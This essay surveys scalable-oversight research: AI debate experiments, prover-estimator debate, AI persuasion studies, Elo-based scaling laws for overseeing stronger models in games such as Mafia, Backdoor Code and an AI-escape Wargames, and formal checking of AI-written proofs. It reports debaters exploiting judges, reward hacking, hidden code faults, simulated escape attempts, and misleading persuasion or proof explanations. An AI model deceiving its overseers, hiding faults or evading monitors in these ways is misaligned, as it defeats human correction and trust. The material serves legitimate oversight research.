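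People did somewhat better in groups. When Carro and colleagues combined several judges' answers and gave more weight to the confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. The judges gained nothing further from discussing the debate with one another after reading it.

Debates had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent after reading them, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9, a drop that could be chance. Gemma-3-4B, a very small model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent, about the level of guessing. Using panels of AI judges didn't reliably help either. When panels of copies of one model discussed their verdicts, a lone judge with the right answer switched to the majority's verdict more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer did. In panels of different models, lone judges with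 the wrong answer switched more often.

These experiments all asked existing models to debate, but developers would mainly want to use debate in training, by rewarding systems for convincing the judge. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) provides the first evidence that debate training makes models less likely to earn high scores without properly doing the task, compared with ordinary training on an AI model's feedback. They also describe a study by Wells and colleagues in which debate training improved accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit weaknesses in the judge.

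### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Some tasks are too large for a judge to assess even after hearing both sides, and the usual solution is to split them up. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one AI system that writes a large change to a program and another that reviews it. The reviewer claims that one function gives a wrong result for a certain input. The system that wrote the change goes through the function step by step to show that it doesn't. The reviewer then disputes a single step, and eventually they disagree only about which version of a software library the company is using. A person can look that up in a minute without understanding the rest of the program.

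*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why something like this is necessary. An AI system may be able to follow a fairly short chain of reasoning that would become impossibly long if it had to spell out every step for a person. The debaters can therefore explore only a small part of the full argument, and they need a good way to choose which part.

This works only if the honest debater can find the mistake. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that tests with human debaters and judges had shown that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They had no remedy. BlueDot Narrated's *Debate Update*, an audio edition of the post, includes their warning that the problem might be an important limit on debate.

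Prime numbers provide the clearest example. Nobody knows a practical way to factor the product of two primes that are each hundreds of digits long, but a quick test shows whether a number is prime without revealing its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that such a product is prime. It splits the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Both debaters can run the quick test, so both know that at least one of these claims is false. The honest debater has to say which one, but it can't. If it guesses a range, the dishonest debater splits that range into smaller ones and makes the same claim about each.

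The judge can't solve this by siding with whoever says there must be a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could say the same about any long argument that was sound. In both cases the judge would see a complicated argument and an opponent who can't point to an error. With prime numbers the judge could run the quick test, but most difficult questions don't have one.

### Estimating how likely a flaw is

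To fix this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues no longer require the honest debater to find the flaw. In their prover-estimator debate, one system, the prover, splits its argument into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, says how likely each claim is to be true. The prover must then pick a claim and say whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach a question simple enough for a person to answer.

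Suppose the prover makes ten claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither system knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 90 per cent chance of being true. The prover wins or loses points according to how far the estimate was from the truth, so if it says that 90 per cent is too low, it gains 0.1 if the claim is true and loses 0.9 if the claim is false. Since it can only guess, its average gain is

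0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

The prover gains nothing by hiding a flaw so well that even the prover can't find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove more generally that an honest estimator can, on average, avoid losing to a dishonest prover without using too much more computation than the prover does.

However, the estimator can also defeat a correct argument by expressing a little doubt about many of its claims. An honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts don't add up to a large doubt about the whole. In a stable argument, if each claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, where ρ should be small.

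Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies have found effective. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong before the drug lost its majority, so ρ is 4. By contrast, if an argument depends on all 100 of its steps, a 1 per cent chance of error in each step could make the conclusion certain to be wrong, so ρ is 100. The theorem guarantees an honest prover a minimum score, which falls quickly as ρ rises. If the debate splits the question three times, the minimum is 1/256 when ρ is 4 but only one in 100 million when ρ is 100, which might be too small a reward to affect training.

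Prover-estimator debate is therefore better suited to conclusions that rest on a lot of overlapping evidence than to long chains of reasoning. The method rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. This is safer than accepting wrong ones, but people would lose some of the benefit of a more capable system. The estimator's work also grows very fast with the number of claims at each stage. The bound in the theorem includes a factor that is 64 for two claims and over a billion for ten.

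The theorem is about idealised debaters, and it assumes that people answer the last, simple question correctly. *Confirmation bias* (2025) warns that people become more likely to defer inappropriately to a system they believe knows more than they do. Random mistakes by the judge might not matter much, but a debater could learn to exploit a mistake that people make consistently. Theorems can also contain mistakes. The first version of this one was wrong because it defined stability incorrectly, and other experts, three of the present authors, found and fixed the error.

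### When the judge hears only one side

Debate needs a second system that is as capable as the first and willing to oppose it, but most people who use AI hear from only one system. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how persuasive such a system can be. Their preprint, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which first appeared in June and has since been revised, reports four experiments with almost 19,000 text conversations. In the first three, people rated how much they agreed with a political policy, discussed it with either an AI system or a human persuader, and rated their agreement again.

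The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of whom had been world champions. They helped to choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. On average, they shifted opinions by 8.3 percentage points more than a neutral conversation did, and the AI systems shifted opinions by a further 4.6 points. Of the people who initially opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

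The AI systems were also better at getting people to act. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional fundraisers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity increased donations by an average of 6.6 pence per person, while an AI system increased them by 21.3 pence. One of the lying chess advisers had guessed that social deception would be among the last skills at which AI became superhuman. AI systems already persuade people better than experts do in text conversations, though persuading people isn't the same as keeping up a deception.

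Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI systems' advantage comes mostly from how much information they provide. The systems wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and length, it was only as persuasive as debaters who had spent another eight hours practising against the AI that beat them.

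The most worrying result for oversight is that people could hardly tell when the persuader was wrong. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought the persuader had made things up. People also felt they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims, as much as from accurate ones.

A judge who hears only one side therefore shouldn't treat being convinced as good evidence that the adviser is right. The debate experiments support this: more persuasive single advisers made Khan and colleagues' judges less accurate, and Carro and colleagues' judges did not benefit from a single adviser. Truthful advisers may still have some advantage, but *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that this advantage was smaller for AI persuaders than for human ones, and suggests it may shrink further as AI becomes more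 persuasive.

The people in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were online volunteers discussing policies on which they often had no strong view or special knowledge, so the results don't show that an AI system could talk a trained auditor out of shutting it down. The AI systems' effect also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. That decline is less reassuring if the judge has to make an irreversible decision straight after the conversation.

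An overseer can limit the volume of information by insisting on short messages and taking time to answer them. In the experiment, doing this removed the AI systems' advantage over the best human persuaders. But the listener still faced a persuader as good as a coached champion debater, with nobody to argue the other side.

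## How oversight success falls as the gap grows: a study of four games

Zane doubted that Alex's way of judging his chess advisers would work across a much larger gap in skill. To find out how large a gap is too large, experimenters need to vary it by testing many overseers with many systems.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) uses four games played by AI models to estimate how the chance of successful oversight depends on the capability gap. In each game, one model acts as the overseer and tries to catch, judge or contain another. The paper then uses these estimates to calculate whether overseers could manage a much more capable system by working up to it in steps.

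### Putting a number on the gap

Their method comes from chess. A player's Elo rating rises with wins and falls with losses, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. If the overseer G has a rating of E_G and the overseen system H has a rating of E_H, the overseer's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

When the ratings are equal, the overseer has a 50 per cent chance of success. The chance falls to 36 per cent if the overseer is 100 points behind, 24 per cent at 200 points, about 9 per cent at 400 and about 1 per cent at 800. Under this formula, oversight doesn't suddenly fail at any particular gap, so anyone who wants to set a limit has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

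Alex was rated about 700 points below his strongest adviser. According to the formula, he would have scored only about 2 per cent of the available points in games against that adviser. But he won his game with his advisers' help, so his rating as a player was a poor guide to how well he could use advice.

Engels and colleagues allow for this by giving each model several ratings. One measures its general ability and comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers without knowing which models wrote them. The others measure how well the model plays a particular game, with separate ratings for the roles of overseer and overseen system.

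### From general ability to skill at a game

General ability doesn't always help. A toddler who can't make a legal chess move will lose every game, and being slightly cleverer won't change that. Above some minimum, cleverer players do better, but in a simple enough game they eventually have nothing left to learn. Two superintelligent players would draw every game of noughts and crosses. Engels and colleagues therefore model skill at a game as flat at first, then rising in a straight line, then flat again as general ability increases. They include the flat parts for a game only if these improve the fit enough to justify the extra complexity.

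They tested the idea on a game with 21 tokens. Two players take turns removing one to four tokens, and whoever takes the last one wins. The first player can guarantee a win by taking one token, then answering each of the opponent's moves with enough tokens to make the two moves total five. The weakest models couldn't play, the middling ones played better as their general ability increased, and the strongest had stopped improving, though they had higher ratings when they moved first. A first player who knows the strategy wins however intelligent the opponent is, so even a child who had learned it could beat a superintelligence from that position.

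Few oversight tasks are likely to favour the overseer so completely. In most, the slope of the rising part matters most, which is how many points of game rating a model gains for each point of general ability. Suppose an overseer and the system it oversees start with equal general ability and equal game ratings, and the system then gains 400 points of general ability. If the system's slope is 0, the overseer still has a 50 per cent chance of winning. The chance is 24 per cent if the slope is 0.5, 9 per cent if it is 1 and 1 per cent if it is 2. The gap in general ability is the same in all four cases, so the gap alone is a poor guide to whether oversight will work. The overseer's own slope also matters, because it determines how much developers gain by using a more capable overseer.

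### Four games with different odds

Mafia is a party game in which a group tries to work out which of its members is secretly an enemy. Here, the overseer model played five villagers and the overseen model played one mafia member. The mafia member eliminated a villager each night, and the survivors discussed their suspicions and voted somebody out each day. Both sides played better as their general ability increased, but the villagers improved more.

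In Debate, the overseen model argued both sides of a question and the overseer was the judge. On all four sets of questions, more capable judges chose the right answer more often, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. One likely reason is that extra ability also helps the debater arguing for the right answer. Kenton and colleagues had found that stronger debaters made judges somewhat more accurate.

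In Backdoor Code, the overseen model tried to hide a deliberate fault in a program, and the overseer had to judge whether the program contained one. Overseers had higher ratings across the whole range of models, partly because the overseen models often failed to create a fault that worked. But the overseen models' ratings rose faster with general ability, so they could overtake the overseers if both continued to improve.

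The more capable models created more faults that worked, but overseers spotted the same share of those faults. If that remained true, the overseen side would stop gaining once nearly all its attempts worked. But later models might also become better at hiding faults, which this experiment can't rule out.

Wargames was a simulated story about a fictional AI company. One model played an AI trying to escape, and another played the monitor trying to contain it. A third model, always Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrated the story and decided who had won. Models with more general ability did better in both roles. The escaping AI seemed to improve more slowly than the monitor, although its results were more scattered. The players needed plans that the narrator found believable, which might not work in a real company.

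The table shows the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the overseen system is 400 points ahead of the overseer in general ability. The estimates assume that the overseer proceeds in several steps where that improves its chances.

| Game | Side that gained more from general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Overseer | 13.5% |
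| Backdoor Code | Overseen system | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Overseer | 9.4% |

At this gap, the success rate in Debate is 51.7 per cent, far higher than in the other games but hardly better than the 50 per cent a judge would get by tossing a coin. Engels and colleagues point out that success in Debate approaches 50 per cent as the gap grows, whereas an overseer who plays the other games at random almost never wins. The 9.4 per cent in Wargames may therefore reflect more skill than the result in Debate.

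In a forum post also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, the researchers recommend designing oversight tasks in which overseers start with an advantage and gain more from general ability than the systems they oversee. This is sensible advice for developers who can choose the task, but a system that wanted to cause harm might be able to choose between misleading a judge, hiding a fault and trying to escape. It would have the best chance wherever its overseers were weakest, so being good at preventing one of these would not protect them much.

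### Overseeing in steps

A trusted overseer that can't manage a very capable system might still manage one slightly more capable than itself. In nested oversight, that system then becomes the trusted overseer of a more capable one, and so on. Several proposals for handing safety work to successive AI systems depend on something like this.

Engels and colleagues' equations show when it helps. Suppose the final system is 500 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability and 300 points ahead at the game, and both sides have a slope of 1. An overseer facing a system with the same general ability as itself would then be 200 points ahead at the game. If developers divide the 500 points into n equal steps, the overseen system's lead at each step is 500/n − 200. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance is

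P(n) = [1 / (1 + 10^((500/n − 200)/400))]^n.

| Steps | Overseen system's lead at each step | Chance of success at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 50 | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | −33 | 55% | 16% |
| 10 | −150 | 70% | 3% |

Smaller steps are each safer, but more of them have to succeed. Even with tiny steps, the overseer would fail about 24 per cent of the time at each one, because it would lose that often to a system with the same general ability. Two steps are best here, but only slightly better than one.

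The overseer's advantage at equal ability makes a much larger difference. Without it, the best chance of success across the same 500-point gap would be 5 per cent, and dividing the gap into steps would lower that chance. If the advantage were 500 points instead of 200, oversight in three steps would succeed 66 per cent of the time. Developers might therefore gain more from choosing a task that favours the overseer than from narrowing the gap.

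The equations also imply, strangely, that oversight can be more likely to succeed when the final system has a larger lead in general ability. If its lead at the game stays at 300 points while its lead in general ability doubles to 1,000, the best chance of success rises from 18 to about 76 per cent, using five or six steps. This is because the game now favours the overseer more, not because more capable systems are safer. A system so far ahead in general ability can be only 300 points ahead at the game if the game strongly favours the overseer. The overseer's advantage at equal ability has risen from 200 to 700 points, which makes every small step much easier.

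Before promoting an untrustworthy system to overseer, developers using nested oversight would also have to change its motives and confirm that the change had worked. None of the games test this step. Villagers who identify the mafia member learn that they can't trust him, and an overseer who finds a deliberate fault in a program learns the same about its author, but the games don't involve reforming either one. The calculation leaves out the risk that developers fail to do so, so its results are probably too optimistic in that respect.

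Developers would also have to succeed every time they repeated the process. If each attempt has a probability c of failing, the chance of no failure in k attempts is (1 − c)^k. That chance drops below half after 69 attempts if the risk is 1 per cent each time, and after seven if it is 10 per cent. Engels and colleagues call the risk for a superintelligence the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton, who is supposed to have estimated the chance that the first nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

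For comparison, they note that the United States requires nuclear reactors to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year. Even in Debate, oversight failed nearly half the time. They don't present the game results as estimates of the real risk, but hope that more realistic games could eventually provide such estimates.

### What the ratings leave out

The 14 models that Engels and colleagues list had Chatbot Arena ratings between 1,103 and 1,377. No two were 400 points apart, so all the success rates in the table extend the fitted lines beyond the gaps tested. The estimates also assume that skill never levels off. Oversight would do better than predicted if the overseen systems levelled off first, and worse if the overseers did. The forum post's warning that success falls to almost nothing beyond a gap of about 1,000 points requires a much longer extrapolation, and it can't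 apply to a single debate, where guessing is right half the time.

All the models were available by April 2025, and much more capable ones have appeared since. Testing newer models would help, but it wouldn't fix the ratings' dependence on human judgement. Chatbot Arena relies on human voters, who can reward a better answer only if they recognise that it is better. Two systems far more capable than the voters might therefore receive similar ratings even if the gap between them were large, so the scale could stop measuring differences at the abilities that matter most for superhuman systems.

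It also doesn't include people. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) makes this point about an earlier set of Mafia games, in which the ratings only compared models with one another. Such ratings can't show whether a 400-point gap is like the gap between a person and a superhuman system. AI judges may not be good substitutes for human judges, since Carro and colleagues found that debate helped people but had mixed effects on AI judges.

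Engels and colleagues also instructed the overseen models to deceive, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to play Wargames so often that the researchers left it out. A poor score might therefore reflect reluctance rather than inability. Training models to deceive over a long period would be more realistic, but outsiders can't retrain many of the models in the study.

Engels and colleagues treat the steps of nested oversight as independent in their calculations. In the example, each of two steps has a 43 per cent chance of success, so the chance that both succeed is 18 per cent. If the steps were linked, that chance could be anywhere from zero, if success at one always meant failure at the other, to 43 per cent, if they always succeeded together. The researchers acknowledge that links between steps could make errors larger or smaller, but their experiments tested only single steps.

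A better measure of an oversight method than winning may be how much it rewards telling the truth compared with deceiving. Sudhir et al. (2025) propose this measure in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, where they also argue that the usual experiments on debate don't generalise to other methods. Their measure is closer to what developers need if they plan to use the method in training.

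### Newer evidence on ability and oversight

Nobody seems to have repeated the full study with newer models, but several later experiments test parts of it. In *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, Costa and Vicente (2025) ran 14,000 games of a smaller version of Mafia with ten models. A detective knows who the mafia member is, both try to convince a villager, and the villager's vote usually decides the game. This is close to Alex's problem, except that the villager hears from one honest adviser and one liar.

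Costa and Vicente found that they could predict the mafia member's chance of winning, p, from three scores:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = v × (m − d).

The score m measures how well the mafia member deceives, d how well the detective reveals the truth, and v how well the villager tells them apart. If d is one point higher than m, the mafia member wins 27 per cent of the time when v is 1 and 12 per cent when v is 2. But if v is 0, the villager is guessing and the detective's skill makes no difference, just as an honest adviser who knows the answer can't help an overseer who can't recognise honesty.

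These scores didn't consistently rise with the size of the model. Grok 3 Mini, a small and cheap model, was the best villager, at 85.7 per cent correct. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the larger models, was right only 50.6 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing. Detectives were also about seven percentage points more successful when they spoke last. Even if success rises with general ability on average, general ability may be a bad way to choose a particular overseer. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) likewise found no link between general ability and how far nine AI monitors fell short of what was possible, though a sample that small could reveal only a large effect.

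Elasky and colleagues found a clearer case of oversight improving across a wide gap. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5 per cent of their logic puzzles on its own, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved only 12.5 per cent. This was the widest gap among their five pairings, but adding a critic still raised the judge's score by 14 points. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models were much closer, solving 68 and 59 per cent of a set of programming problems, and adding a critic made no clear difference. The two pairings did different tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gap. But the Gemini result shows that a judge that could rarely solve the problems itself could still judge better with a critic's help.

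Other overseers can't act on what they learn. *Thinking Out Loud* (Coffey, Odoi and colleagues, 2026) found that in simulated used-car sales, less capable AI buyers often accepted bad deals even after a monitor warned them that the seller was hiding something.

*FormalJudge* (2026) describes a way to make the overseer's task easier. An AI judge only extracts individual facts from the record of what an agent did, and a conventional program called a solver works out what follows from them. The experiment used models of four sizes and tested all 16 pairings of a judge with an agent that might be deceptive. Ordinary AI judges became less accurate as the agents became more capable, and asking the judges to reason step by step didn't reliably help. With the solver, even the smallest judge detected deception by the largest agents far more accurately than the best ordinary judge did.

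A persuasive explanation can't affect the solver, which only tests whether the facts satisfy a set of formal rules. But somebody still has to choose the right rules, and the judge has to extract the facts correctly.

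## Machine-written mathematics: checking work that no peer has understood

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with implications for how prime numbers are spread out. He had found the proof, which was 17 million lines of computer code, with Claude, the company's AI model. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Alpöge did not yet fully understand the code. He warned in a footnote that his summary of the parts Claude had worked out "might make zero sense". By the next day, others had checked the proof and declared it correct.

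The people checking the proof did not have to master its ideas first. This makes mathematics the strongest counterexample to the claim that oversight must fail once nobody can follow the work.

### How a proof assistant works

Alpöge's code is in Lean, a proof assistant, which is software that separates the job of finding a proof from the job of checking it. The user begins with a formal statement of the theorem, in a language that leaves no room for ambiguity. A file of problems from the American Institute of Mathematics states the Riemann Hypothesis in one line:

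`theorem riemann_hypothesis : RiemannHypothesis := by sorry`

The word after the colon refers to a definition in Mathlib, a large shared library of formal mathematics. Alpöge's 17 million lines in effect replace the word "sorry", which marks a missing proof.

A formal proof has to justify every inference. To prove that the sum of two even numbers a and b is even, the author uses the definition of "even" to write a as 2k and b as 2m, where k and m are whole numbers. The sum is then 2k + 2m, which equals 2(k + m) by the distributive law and is therefore even by definition. Lean can fill in small steps like these automatically, and an AI system can write the whole proof.

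A small program called the kernel then checks the finished proof. It accepts a step only if the step follows by one of Lean's fixed rules from a definition, an axiom or something already proved, so the author's reputation and persuasiveness don't affect the result. Because the kernel doesn't have to discover anything, it can be far simpler than the system that wrote the proof.

The author's motives make no difference, because even a proof written by a careless or hostile system has to pass the kernel. A sound kernel therefore provides a guarantee in the strict sense, though only about one theorem. John D. Cook's *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) points out that producing formal proofs was too tedious for most research until very recently. AI systems have made it much easier.

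### Proving the wrong theorem

The kernel can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody had proved for centuries, is that every even number n above 2 is the sum of two primes. A correct formal version requires numbers p and q such that both are prime and p + q = n. Suppose the author instead requires numbers p and q such that, if both are prime, then p + q = n. This version is trivial to prove by setting p and q to 4. Since 4 is not prime, the "if" condition is false, which makes the whole statement true for every n. The kernel would correctly accept the proof, but a person would have to notice that it doesn't prove Goldbach's conjecture.

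Real mistakes can be just as basic. *MENTA v6* (González, 2025) announced a Lean formalisation of a statement equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis, "verified without sorry". Within minutes, a reader of the Lean forum pointed to a line labelled in its comment as a stub, or placeholder, for the zeta function, which is the function the hypothesis is about. A theorem that relies on such a stub may be valid and still not concern the zeta function.

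A formal proof can also leave the difficult part in its assumptions. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) describes a Lean library about the breakdown of the equations for fluid flow. The library compiles with no unproven step, but its theorems are about sequences and functions of real numbers, and they apply to fluids only if further assumptions hold. The paper states this openly, but a reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the library could easily be misled.

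### The Riemann Hypothesis, checked in a day

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists the checks volunteers ran on Alpöge's proof. The formal statement was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same proof file. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly the theorem stated in Mathlib. Several checking programs, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these programs come with formal proofs, relative to standard set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. The checkers worked from an inert copy, so malicious code in the original files could not have affected them.

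Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published his own check, finding that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms (unwire.hk, *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題*, 2026). This means nobody had added an extra assumption.

The proof described in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* could be wrong even if no checker had a bug, because every checker used the same definitions from Mathlib. If the definition of the zeta function were wrong, running more checkers would not reveal it. The article argues that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at the same time, which leaves out this kind of correlated failure, where several checkers fail together and adding more gives little protection.

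A mistaken definition is very unlikely here, because people had studied the definition before anyone had a proof to defend. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described the formal theory and the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in a refereed journal paper, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. They had also used the theory to prove a classical theorem about primes, and that proof would probably have failed if the definitions had been badly mistaken. This protection would be missing if an AI system wrote both the statement and the proof.

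Checking a proof by reading it is much slower than checking it by computer. Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a rival proof of the Riemann Hypothesis without AI and shared the 900-page draft with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. They were still working through it when computers finished checking Alpöge's far longer proof.

### Navier–Stokes: one theorem, two proofs

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, announced a result that an unreleased model had produced earlier. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow could reach infinite speed in a finite time. About 10,000 copies of the model worked together, and 88 hours after the first agents started, they had a proof that it could. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then wrote and verified a Lean version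 in 17 hours.

The result applies when a smooth outside force pushes the fluid. This settles two of the four statements in the official version of the problem, but *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that most people have the unforced version in mind. The same review found that the first two outside papers about the result assumed it was correct, so neither confirmed or refuted it.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, then compared OpenAI's written proof with its Lean proof and found that they don't match. In one place, the written proof controls a quantity with four extra derivatives of a function, whereas the Lean proof needs five. In another, the two proofs reach different bounds by different arguments. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is true, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong,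 but they argue that the Lean code can't show that the written proof is right.

They demonstrate the problem with a much simpler theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a "proof" that factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is wrong, because at x = 0 the original expression equals 1 and the factorised one equals −1. When asked to put this argument into Lean, the model instead used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof of the theorem. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might conclude that the faulty argument was sound.

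When an AI system keeps revising its Lean code until the kernel accepts it, nothing requires the code to follow the original argument, and the system has an incentive to depart from that argument if it is wrong. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Their claim concerns the worst case, so a particular paper may still be easy to translate, but the mismatches in OpenAI's proof show that the problem arises in practice.

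This matters for overseeing AI because people learn from the explanation. If an engineer borrows a method from the written proof, a certificate for a different method doesn't show that the borrowed one is sound. An AI system could give its overseers a true conclusion and a misleading explanation of why it is true.

Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result, this time with no outside force, on the same day as the Riemann proof. According to Hindustan Times, the Navier–Stokes proof depends on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released. Without it, outsiders can't fully check the proof.

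### 722 manuscripts and too few referees

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, which it had tested on about 4,000 problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some of the claims, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known open problem in theoretical computer science. OpenAI had consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about the release, but the group did not endorse the findings.

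OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. A sign error in one invalidated its argument and a construction that the other two relied on. The company revised another 14, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the error, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

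At the end of November, only about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean formalisation. Sutherland expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worried mainly about the results without a Lean formalisation. OpenAI's own *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) had described the correctness of research-level proofs as hard to establish without expert review.

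| Result | What checkers have established | What remains at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann Hypothesis | Independent checks of both the statement and the Lean proof succeeded | Explaining the ideas, publication and general acceptance |
| Navier–Stokes with a force | OpenAI's Lean proof supports the theorem | Refereeing the written proof, which differs from the Lean one |
| Navier–Stokes without a force | No complete outside check reported | Release and checking of the numerical certificate |
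| Manuscripts with Lean proofs, about 42% of main results | The formal statements follow from Lean's axioms | Judging the statements, the written arguments and their importance |
| Manuscripts without Lean proofs | Varies, and three manuscripts have failed | Formalisation or human refereeing |

Refereeing times vary widely. Loeffler and Stoll submitted their paper in March 2025 and the journal accepted it in June. When Thomas Hales submitted a proof of Kepler's conjecture about packing spheres in 1998, twelve referees spent about four years on it and could say only that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct. Hales then led a project that completed a formal proof in 2014. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars each for the Riemann and Navier–Stokes problems, will consider awarding a prize only after a solution has been published, at least two more years have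 passed and mathematicians generally accept it. On 22 November it still listed the Riemann Hypothesis as unsolved.

At four years per manuscript, checking the unverified part of OpenAI's release could occupy specialists for a very long time. Most papers are easier to check than Hales's, but somebody also has to decide which ones deserve the effort. A kernel can't make that decision, because it checks only whether a proof is correct, not whether the theorem is worth reading. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. He thought only seven were relevant, and only one had a formal verification.

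A later result can prove a claim without showing that the original argument for it was correct. One of OpenAI's manuscripts claims that the zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. Under the Riemann Hypothesis, every nontrivial zero has real part exactly 1/2, so Alpöge's theorem implies the earlier claim, but OpenAI's argument for it could still contain a mistake.

### How a weak verifier can question an unlimited prover

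A Lean proof contains every step, and the kernel must check them all. Complexity theorists have found that a verifier can sometimes check a claim with far less work. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing time questions a prover that has unlimited computing power and may give false answers.

Suppose the prover claims to know the total of a table whose entries come from a formula. In a very small example, the formula is

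g(x, y) = 2x + 3xy + y,

where x and y can each be 0 or 1. The four entries are 0, 1, 2 and 6, so the total is 9. The verifier doesn't add them up. It asks the prover to add over y only and leave x open, and an honest prover answers h(x) = 7x + 1. The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = 1 + 8 = 9. It then picks a random value for x from a range of a million numbers. If it picks 5, the prover is committed to the claim that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = h(5) = 36, which is true because the two terms are 10 and 26.

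A prover who claimed that the total was 10 would have to give a false formula for h, because the true one adds up to 9. The true and false formulas describe different straight lines, which meet at most once. Unless the verifier picks the number where they meet, out of a million, the prover must then defend another false claim, about a smaller table.

With 100 variables instead of two, the table has about 10³⁰ entries, but the verifier needs only 100 rounds and then evaluates the formula once itself. If the formula is as simple in each variable as this one, the chance that a lie goes undetected is at most 100 in a million, or one in 10,000. The verifier can reduce this chance further by choosing from a wider range.

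In 1990, Adi Shamir built on a method by Carsten Lund and colleagues to prove that conversations like this can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE, a result written as IP = PSPACE. PSPACE is the set of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only moderately with the size of the question, however long it takes. It includes many problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time, such as determining who can force a win in certain board games.

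The theorem holds however clever or dishonest the prover is, which makes it striking to anyone worried about a capability gap. But it assumes that the verifier calculates without error and that the prover can't predict the verifier's random numbers. The question must also be stated in exact mathematical form, and an honest prover may need more computing power than any real machine has.

When Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, they also proved a related result about two competing systems. Suppose a judge must decide whether White can force a win in some board game within 60 moves. There may be far too many possible games to examine, but one debater can play White and the other Black, and the judge only has to look at the final position to see who won. If White can force a win, a perfect player will win as White whatever Black does.

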